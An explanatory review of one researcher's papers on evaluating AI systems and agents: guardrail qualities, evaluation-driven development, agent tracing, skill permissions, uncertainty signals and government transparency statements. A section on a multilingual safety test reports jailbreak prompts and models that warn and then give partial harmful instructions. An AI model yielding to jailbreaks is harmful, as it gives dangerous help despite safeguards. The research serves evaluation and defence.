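| Capability evaluation | Finding out what a general AI can do, including things nobody planned | See whether the assistant can write malicious code |
| Risk assessment | Judging how likely harm is and how bad it would be | Estimate the chance and cost of a privacy breach |
| Impact assessment | Studying wider and longer-term effects | Study what happens to older customers if the assistant replaces branches |

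Some evaluation, such as verifying a requirement by reading the code, doesn't require running the system. Testing always involves running something, and includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

The framework also distinguishes accuracy, which is how well a model or system completes its task, from correctness, which is whether the whole system works as specified and as users expect. For example, a translation program could produce accurate translations but still be incorrect because it saves them under the wrong file name.

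### Why testing the model is not enough

Xia and Zhu use the example of a self-parking car to explain why model evaluation and system evaluation need to be separate. The car needs a model to recognise objects, but it also needs to manoeuvre precisely and avoid obstacles.

Suppose the model recognises every pillar and pedestrian in 10,000 test photographs. The car can still hit a pillar if the steering turns the wheels slightly too far or the braking software reacts too late to the model's warning. Both faults lie outside the model, so testing it on more photographs wouldn't reveal them. The evaluator has to test the whole car, on the road or in a simulator.

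The framework classifies evaluations of both components and whole systems. At the component level, engineers evaluate data, models, guardrails and conventional software separately. They check data for accuracy, completeness, consistency and timeliness, and for bias and privacy problems. At the system level, they evaluate the assembled product in its surroundings.

The taxonomy also distinguishes narrow AI, which does a specific task or set of tasks, from general AI, which can handle many tasks, including some its developers never intended. General AI in this sense includes today's large language models and doesn't have to match human intelligence.

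| | Narrow AI | General AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Quality and risk, such as robustness and bias; accuracy, through tests for the particular task | Quality, risk and accuracy, through benchmarks and further tests; capabilities, through benchmarks and red teaming |
| System | The same concerns for the whole product, plus usability, maintainability and correct functioning | Quality and risk against laws and standards; accuracy and correctness; capabilities with the system's tools, guardrails and users |

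A general AI system can have very different capabilities from the model inside it. A language model that can only write text can't empty a bank account, but it might if a developer connects it to a payment tool. A guardrail can instead block something the model could otherwise do. A developer who evaluates the model before adding these parts will misjudge what the finished system can do.

The classification has some weaknesses. Xia and coauthors include "highly capable Narrow AI" among the advanced systems that raise safety concerns, but reserve capability evaluation for general AI. A narrow protein-design model might also be able to design toxins, and an evaluator would have to catch that ability when assessing risk instead. The paper also uses the term "benchmark" somewhat inconsistently, defining benchmarks as public datasets and metrics but giving the EU AI Act as an example.

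A bigger omission is the integration of AI and conventional software, which the paper calls critical but leaves out of scope. In the parking example, the late braking could come from this integration, if the model sends its warning in time but the braking software reads it late. The paper makes a good case for testing the whole car, but doesn't explain how to trace a failure like this to its cause.

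### Judging guardrails

Guardrails are the mechanisms that keep a system's behaviour within set limits. Developers can train them into a model or build them around it, and Xia and Zhu put more emphasis on those outside the model. They propose four qualities for judging a guardrail:

- **Generalisability:** it stays effective across different models, systems and situations.
- **Customisability:** people can adjust it to the needs of each deployment.
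- **Interpretability:** human users can understand it.
- **Standards alignment:** it follows the relevant safety, ethical and regulatory standards.

The paper's example of customisability is a car guardrail that detects when drivers take their hands off the wheel. It might only issue a warning in one region but start to slow the car down in another. The same guardrail can illustrate the other qualities. It should work in more than one model of car, the driver should understand why the car is slowing down, and its response should comply with local road rules.

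These qualities can conflict. Every local adjustment creates another version of the guardrail, and an evaluator would have to test each one separately, because showing that the warning version works in one region does little to show that the slowing version works in another.

The four qualities also leave out how often a guardrail prevents harm, because Xia and coauthors deliberately focus on the inherent characteristics of guardrails rather than their effectiveness. Generalisability does require a guardrail to remain effective in new situations, but the paper sets no measure or minimum level for this. A hands-off warning could be adjustable, easy to understand and legal, and still fail to wake a sleeping driver. A company would need to test separately whether the warning works.

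### Who evaluates what

The last part of the framework maps evaluations to the stages of an AI system's lifecycle and to six roles in its supply chain. It adapts NIST's risk management framework, and covers the whole development lifecycle so that evaluation isn't left to a single check before release. The roles are as follows, again with the bank's assistant as the example:

| Role | What it does | Example |
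| --- | --- | --- |
| AI producer | Designs, develops, tests and supplies models or components | The company that trains the language model |
| AI provider | Offers a platform, product or service that uses AI | The software firm that sells the assistant |
| AI partner | Supplies related services, such as data, integration or auditing | An outside auditor |
| AI deployer | Makes the system or its outputs available to others | The bank |
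| AI user | Uses or relies on the system | A customer asking about a loan |
| Affected entity | Feels the effects of the system's decisions or behaviour | A customer's spouse, whose details the assistant discloses |

The roles matter because no single organisation can test everything. The producer can test the language model's general abilities before release, but doesn't know which databases the bank will connect to it. The provider can test the assembled assistant, but only the bank can test it with the bank's own records and rules. After launch, customers will run into problems that none of the three predicted. The spouse may never have used the assistant, so a survey of users would miss that complaint.

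One organisation can have several roles. A bank that trained its own model would be both producer and deployer, and an organisation that uses AI sometimes also deploys it. The mapping is therefore flexible, but companies would still need contracts or rules to settle who pays for an evaluation, who can see the results, and who can stop a release because of them.

The framework comes from a five-page conceptual paper and was not tested on a real system. The paper offers no evidence that teams using the shared vocabulary misunderstand each other less, or that they find more faults than teams with an ordinary test plan. A trial would be needed to show whether these particular categories and roles are useful, though not to justify testing whole systems, since the parking example is enough to show that a dangerous car can contain a good model.

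Xia and Zhu also acknowledge that the taxonomy doesn't fully explain how its dimensions interact, such as general benchmarks and tests for a specific setting. For example, if a language model does well on a general safety benchmark, a bank using it still has to decide how much of its own testing it can skip. They present the mapping as groundwork for a later integrated framework that would cover these interactions. Xia and coauthors have since taken up part of the problem through evaluation-driven development for AI agents.

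## Evaluation and operation of AI agents, 2024 to 2026

An AI agent is harder to test than a model that only answers questions, because it chooses its own steps and each step can change the situation it faces next. In November 2024, Xia, Lu and colleagues proposed in *Evaluation-Driven Development and Operations of LLM Agents* that developers keep evaluating an agent after release and use the results to redesign it. They expanded the paper in March 2025, and in a later revision added "Operations" to the title and introduced the abbreviation EDDOps.

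### Evaluation-driven development

The March 2025 version starts with a review of 134 academic sources and 27 from outside academic publishing, such as company reports and blog posts.

| Approach to evaluation | Academic sources (of 134) | Other sources (of 27) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluates only before release | 125 | 12 |
| Goes beyond fixed test cases | 3 | 5 |
| Uses results to improve the agent | 39 | 22 |
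| Relies on automated evaluators alone | 118 | 12 |

This contrast comes partly from who wrote the sources. A researcher without users can't evaluate an agent after release, and a company that blogs about evaluation probably does more of it than its competitors. Some of the paper's other figures look wrong. It gives the same three academic counts (89, 29 and 16) for two different questions, one about measuring final outcomes or intermediate steps and the other about testing models or whole systems. It is possible but unlikely that all three counts would match.

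The process model has four steps:

1. **Plan the evaluation.** The team collects the users' goals, the legal requirements and the first design of the agent. It ranks the risks by how severe the harm would be, how sensitive the field is and how much risk the people involved will accept.
2. **Develop test cases.** Public benchmarks provide a baseline. The team then adds cases from specialist documents and experts, and can use a language model to write rare ones. Results from earlier evaluations also go in here.
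3. **Evaluate before and after release.** Before release, the team runs the test cases under controlled conditions. Afterwards it monitors real use. In both stages it checks the final answer and the steps behind it, such as the agent's plan, the documents it retrieved and the output of its tools.
4. **Analyse and improve.** Some fixes happen while the agent is running, such as switching to another tool when one keeps failing. Others need redevelopment, which can mean new guardrails, a different workflow or a different model. The team also updates the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough to use.

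Xia and colleagues warn that changing an agent too much while it is in use can make it unstable. Such changes also make earlier test results less reliable, because customers are no longer using quite the same agent that passed.

### From a failure to a new test

Suppose an agent that helps tax advisers gives one of them last year's limit for a deduction. The adviser reports the mistake, and the developers find from the record of the run that the agent retrieved both last year's guidance and this year's but used the older one. Testing only the final answer would have revealed the error but not its cause.

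The developers temporarily send questions about annual limits to a human reviewer. They also write a new test that puts both documents in the agent's library and checks both the answer and which document the agent uses. Then they change the design so that the software removes old guidance before it reaches the model.

The new test passes, but an older one, about a client filing a late return for last year, now fails because the filter removes guidance the agent needs. The developers change the filter to select guidance for the year of the return rather than the current year. Both tests then pass, and the developers release the new version and watch for further mistakes about dates. They keep the new test so that a later change can't bring the error back unnoticed.

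The paper's reference architecture assigns each part of this loop to a layer. The supply chain layer covers the work before release and stores the test cases, safety cases and results. The agent layer contains the working agent, including its planning, memory, tools and guardrails. The operation layer handles monitoring and evaluation, and can trigger a quick adjustment, human intervention or redevelopment.

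### How well the approach held up

Xia and colleagues tried the process model on a real project, an assistant that helps Australian tax professionals by searching the tax office's documents. They built test cases with tax professionals and representatives of the tax office. The evaluation uncovered redundant searches and irrelevant citations, so the team changed the workflow. The team also tightened the retrieval guardrails to keep out sensitive or outdated information.

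However, the researchers worked on the project mainly before release. They tried the monitoring tools in a simulation, not with advisers using the finished product, so the case study barely tested the part of the approach that is supposed to distinguish it from ordinary testing. The paper also gives no scores from before and after the changes. Its other support for the process model is a few industry reports that describe similar practices.

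The evidence for the reference architecture is weaker. The team compared its features with those of two earlier architectures, both by groups that included Lu and Zhu, and argued that it meets nine quality attributes from an international software standard. These checks can reveal a missing component, but someone would have to build a system to test whether the components work well together.

*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (Kang and Wang, 2026) adapts EDDOps to Amazon's AgentCore platform, where evaluation results determine whether an agent is registered, promoted or retired.

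### Recording what an agent does

The tax example depends on a good record of the run. AgentOps is the practice of monitoring and managing agents in use. The *AgentOps Pattern Catalogue*, an 18-page article with Xia as first of six authors, covers architectural patterns for operating agents safely and observably. Adelaide University lists it as a 2026 publication in *Information and Software Technology*.

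Two of his coauthors had worked on the same problem earlier. In *A Taxonomy of AgentOps for Enabling Observability of Foundation Model based Agents*, Dong, Lu and Zhu (2024) point out that an agent combines workflows, document retrieval, prompts and other components, and that users, developers and deployers all have a stake in it. A record of the agent's final answer leaves out most of this.

Monitoring tools usually collect metrics, logs and traces, according to *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey by other researchers. Metrics are measurements such as response time or cost, logs record individual events, and a trace connects the events from one request. In the survey's example, a planning agent receives a refund request and splits it into a policy check, the refund and a final verification. If the refund turns out to be wrong, a developer can use the request's trace identifier to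 find the step that failed. More detailed records make this easier, but they cost more to store and may contain customers' private information.

### Agent skills

*Harnessing Agent Skills*, from June 2026, also deals with records and control, but for one part of an agent, its skills. A skill is a reusable package of instructions and resources, stored outside the model, that an agent loads or applies during a run. A company might write one for preparing its monthly report and give it to several agents.

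Xia and colleagues searched for skill-related practices in May 2026. They narrowed 207 records of practitioner systems to 36 systems, and 377 academic records to 51 papers. From these they extracted 342 practices, grouped them into 50 candidate patterns, then merged or discarded candidates until ten patterns remained. They have since revised the paper with evidence gathered in October.

The paper distinguishes a stored skill from its use in a run and from the resulting behaviour. Anthropic's skill for PDF files, for example, is stored as a package with a main instruction file, a second file about forms and some helper scripts. In a published demonstration, Claude reads the main file and then the one about forms, and the loaded instructions are the skill in use. The behaviour is what Claude observably does, including reading those files. A log of the reading shows that Claude loaded the instructions,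 but not that it followed them.

These distinctions help locate faults. If an agent fills in a form badly, the skill's stored instructions may be wrong, the software may have loaded an old version, or the model may have failed to follow a correct instruction. Rewriting the skill would fix only the first problem.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

A skill may contain instructions to delete a file, but the agent still needs permission, which the host (the application running the agent) grants or denies under its own rules. An agent with read-only access can't delete the file even with those instructions, and an agent can have permission to delete files without loading any skill.

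Some hosts do take a skill's list of tools into account. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a skill for saving changes to a program can list three commands that the host will approve in advance. The approval lasts only for the turn in which someone invokes the skill, but the instructions can stay in the agent's context for longer, so the agent may still have an instruction to run a command that is no longer approved in advance.

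Advance approval can also be too broad. GitHub's documentation for Copilot CLI describes an image-conversion skill that can pre-approve the shell, so a user who wants to convert a picture may also be approving commands of almost any kind. In the Deep Agents configuration that the researchers tested, by contrast, the same kind of declaration reached the model's prompt but did not affect permissions. A company moving a skill to a new host therefore has to check how that host treats the skill's declarations.

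### The ten patterns

The first five patterns in the table are the core ones, and the other five support them.

| Pattern | Function |
| --- | --- |
| Progressive Skill Activation | Show short descriptions first and load the full instructions when needed |
| Skill–Execution Authority Separation | Let the host decide permissions, with the skill's declarations as one input |
| Verifiable Skill Contract | Check a run against criteria written for the skill |
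| Runtime Skill Bill of Materials | Record which skills and versions took part in a run |
| Skill–Agent Co-Evolution Loop | Use evidence from runs to revise stored skills, after validation |
| Skill Eligibility Gate | Admit only skills that meet conditions such as trust or compatibility |
| Skill Scope Cascade | Settle which skill applies when, say, a company and a project each have one |
| Skill Resource Materialisation Boundary | Treat reading a skill's files and running its scripts as separate decisions |
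| Skill Extension Bundle | Package instructions with the code and settings they need |
| Runtime Skill Repair | Adapt a failing skill for the current run without changing the stored copy |

Progressive activation saves context space because an agent with 200 skills doesn't have to read 200 sets of instructions before starting work. But the agent has to choose from short descriptions, and a vague description can lead it to the wrong skill. The descriptions can also influence the agent before it has loaded anything, so the eligibility gate comes first.

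The Runtime Skill Bill of Materials extends Xia's earlier work on software inventories. An ordinary inventory lists what is installed, whereas this record would show which version of a skill an agent used when it made a particular mistake. It needs consistent identifiers across several logs, and an incomplete record could give false assurance. The full version is a proposal that combines mechanisms from different systems.

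The co-evolution loop can make an agent's useful workaround part of a shared skill, but a fix for one customer's unusual problem can also spread this way to every agent that uses the skill. Strict validation reduces this risk but also slows down good changes.

### The reference architecture and eight systems

A refund skill can illustrate the architecture's four layers. The Supply Chain layer stores the skill and controls its updates. Mediation decides whether the skill is eligible for a run and, if so, loads it. Execution Control determines whether the agent may issue the refund and enforces the decision. Evidence and Feedback records what happened, checks it where necessary and proposes changes to the skill.

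Two parts span all four layers. One supplies the rules and configuration, and the other supplies shared identifiers so that an auditor can trace a refund to the skill version and permission decision behind it.

Xia and colleagues compared the architecture with eight systems, rating each on nine responsibilities. Three of the systems are coding agents: Claude Code, Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex. The others are Aeon, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw, Snowflake's Cortex Agents and Microsoft's Agent Framework.

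| Responsibilities | Realised | Partial | Not established |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six in the first three layers | 47 | 1 | 0 |
| Recording evidence from runs | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Verifying the use of a skill | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Improving stored skills from evidence | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The Evidence and Feedback layer has 14 of the 15 partial or unestablished ratings. Only one of its ten "realised" ratings is unconditional, and the other nine depend on an optional workflow or a particular configuration. A company that just installs one of these systems may therefore get less than the table suggests.

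The contrast between the layers is probably real, but the method may exaggerate it. All eight systems were among the 36 used to develop the architecture, so a good fit in the first three layers isn't surprising. The patterns for recording and verification came mainly from research systems, so commercial products had a harder standard to meet. The ratings also rely mostly on public documentation. "Not established" means the researchers found no adequate evidence of a function, but a product could have the function even if its vendor hasn't described it.

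After a pilot in which two researchers assessed 12 systems, Xia did the remaining source assessment, synthesis and mapping, and discussed ambiguous cases with coauthors. The team published the reasons for each rating so others can check them, but had no second set of ratings for comparison. The literature was also very new, and the researchers read 50 of the 51 academic papers as preprints, 43 of them from 2026.

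The researchers also applied parts of the architecture to Deep Agents and Hermes Agent. These tests exposed gaps between the documented controls and what they covered in practice, and those findings are stronger evidence of the architecture's usefulness than the ratings. But the study didn't measure whether teams using the architecture have fewer accidents, or whether an experienced security engineer would have found the same gaps without it.

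### Uncertainty that changes meaning

Recording a model's confidence isn't enough if another part of the system misinterprets it. Xia is also first of six authors of a literature survey on this problem. Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, follow signals of uncertainty within a model, between software components, and out to users and organisations. They write each use of a signal as

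*u* = ⟨*s*, *o*, *d*, *r*, (*a*, *c*)⟩

Here *s* is the signal, *o* is what it concerns, *d* is the decision it serves, and *r* is where it becomes available. *a* identifies whose uncertainty the signal expresses, and *c* identifies who or what acts on it.

In the survey's example, an employee asks whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop purchase. The assistant finds rules for employees but little about contractors. At first, its confidence in the draft answer stays inside the model, so both *a* and *c* are the model. When the surrounding software uses that confidence to decide whether to involve a human, *r* and *c* change, but *a* is still the model. If the employee then sees a warning, the signal also has a new purpose.

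The notation makes a common mistake easier to see. A model might be 90 per cent confident that its draft matches the rules it found, and the software might display this as a 90 per cent chance that the purchase is allowed. If the rule on contractors is missing from those rules, the displayed figure has no basis. The notation describes such changes in meaning but doesn't calculate the correct probability. The survey leaves open how to measure whether a signal keeps its meaning and how to combine uncertainty from several components.

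### Testing safeguards in ten languages

Xia had a smaller part in an international test of language models, as the 14th of 46 listed contributors. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in English and nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The Singapore AI Safety Institute led the work. The teams translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). A third model judged the answers, and people checked its judgements.

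Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of those in English. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In some languages the models gave a warning but then provided part of the harmful instructions. These answers are hard to classify, and Vij and colleagues concluded that automated judging still needs human oversight.

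Most results came from one run per language, with few human reviewers. Translation also affected the test, because a Telugu prompt that keeps an English name mixes two languages. Both models date from 2024, so the advice on running multilingual tests is more useful now than the scores.

### Australian government transparency statements

Australian policy requires most central government bodies to publish a statement about their use of AI. Xia is third of six authors on *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The team searched the websites of 173 eligible bodies in November 2025 and found statements from 101. They may have missed a few with unusual titles, but 72 missing statements is a lot when publication is mandatory.

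The researchers sorted all 2,923 sentences by subject. Every statement mentioned compliance with regulations and 92 per cent mentioned monitoring, but only 41 per cent defined AI. Agencies often promised that a human would make the final decision but did not explain how that person would review the AI's work. Many excluded systems based on fixed rules, so a system whose rules came from a trained model could go undisclosed even if it kept the model's errors.

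The typical statement had only about 500 words but needed a university-level reader. The statements averaged 1.55 out of 4 for plain language, compared with 1.84 for 50 other government documents. GPT-5 assigned these scores, and a human checked only ten of them. GPT-5 gave no statement a point for simple words, and Pan and colleagues list "prepare" among the bureaucratic terms that counted against the statements, so the standard may have been too strict. The missing explanations of human review are a more serious problem, because a reader can't tell from a promise of oversight whether anyone has the time or authority to overrule the AI.
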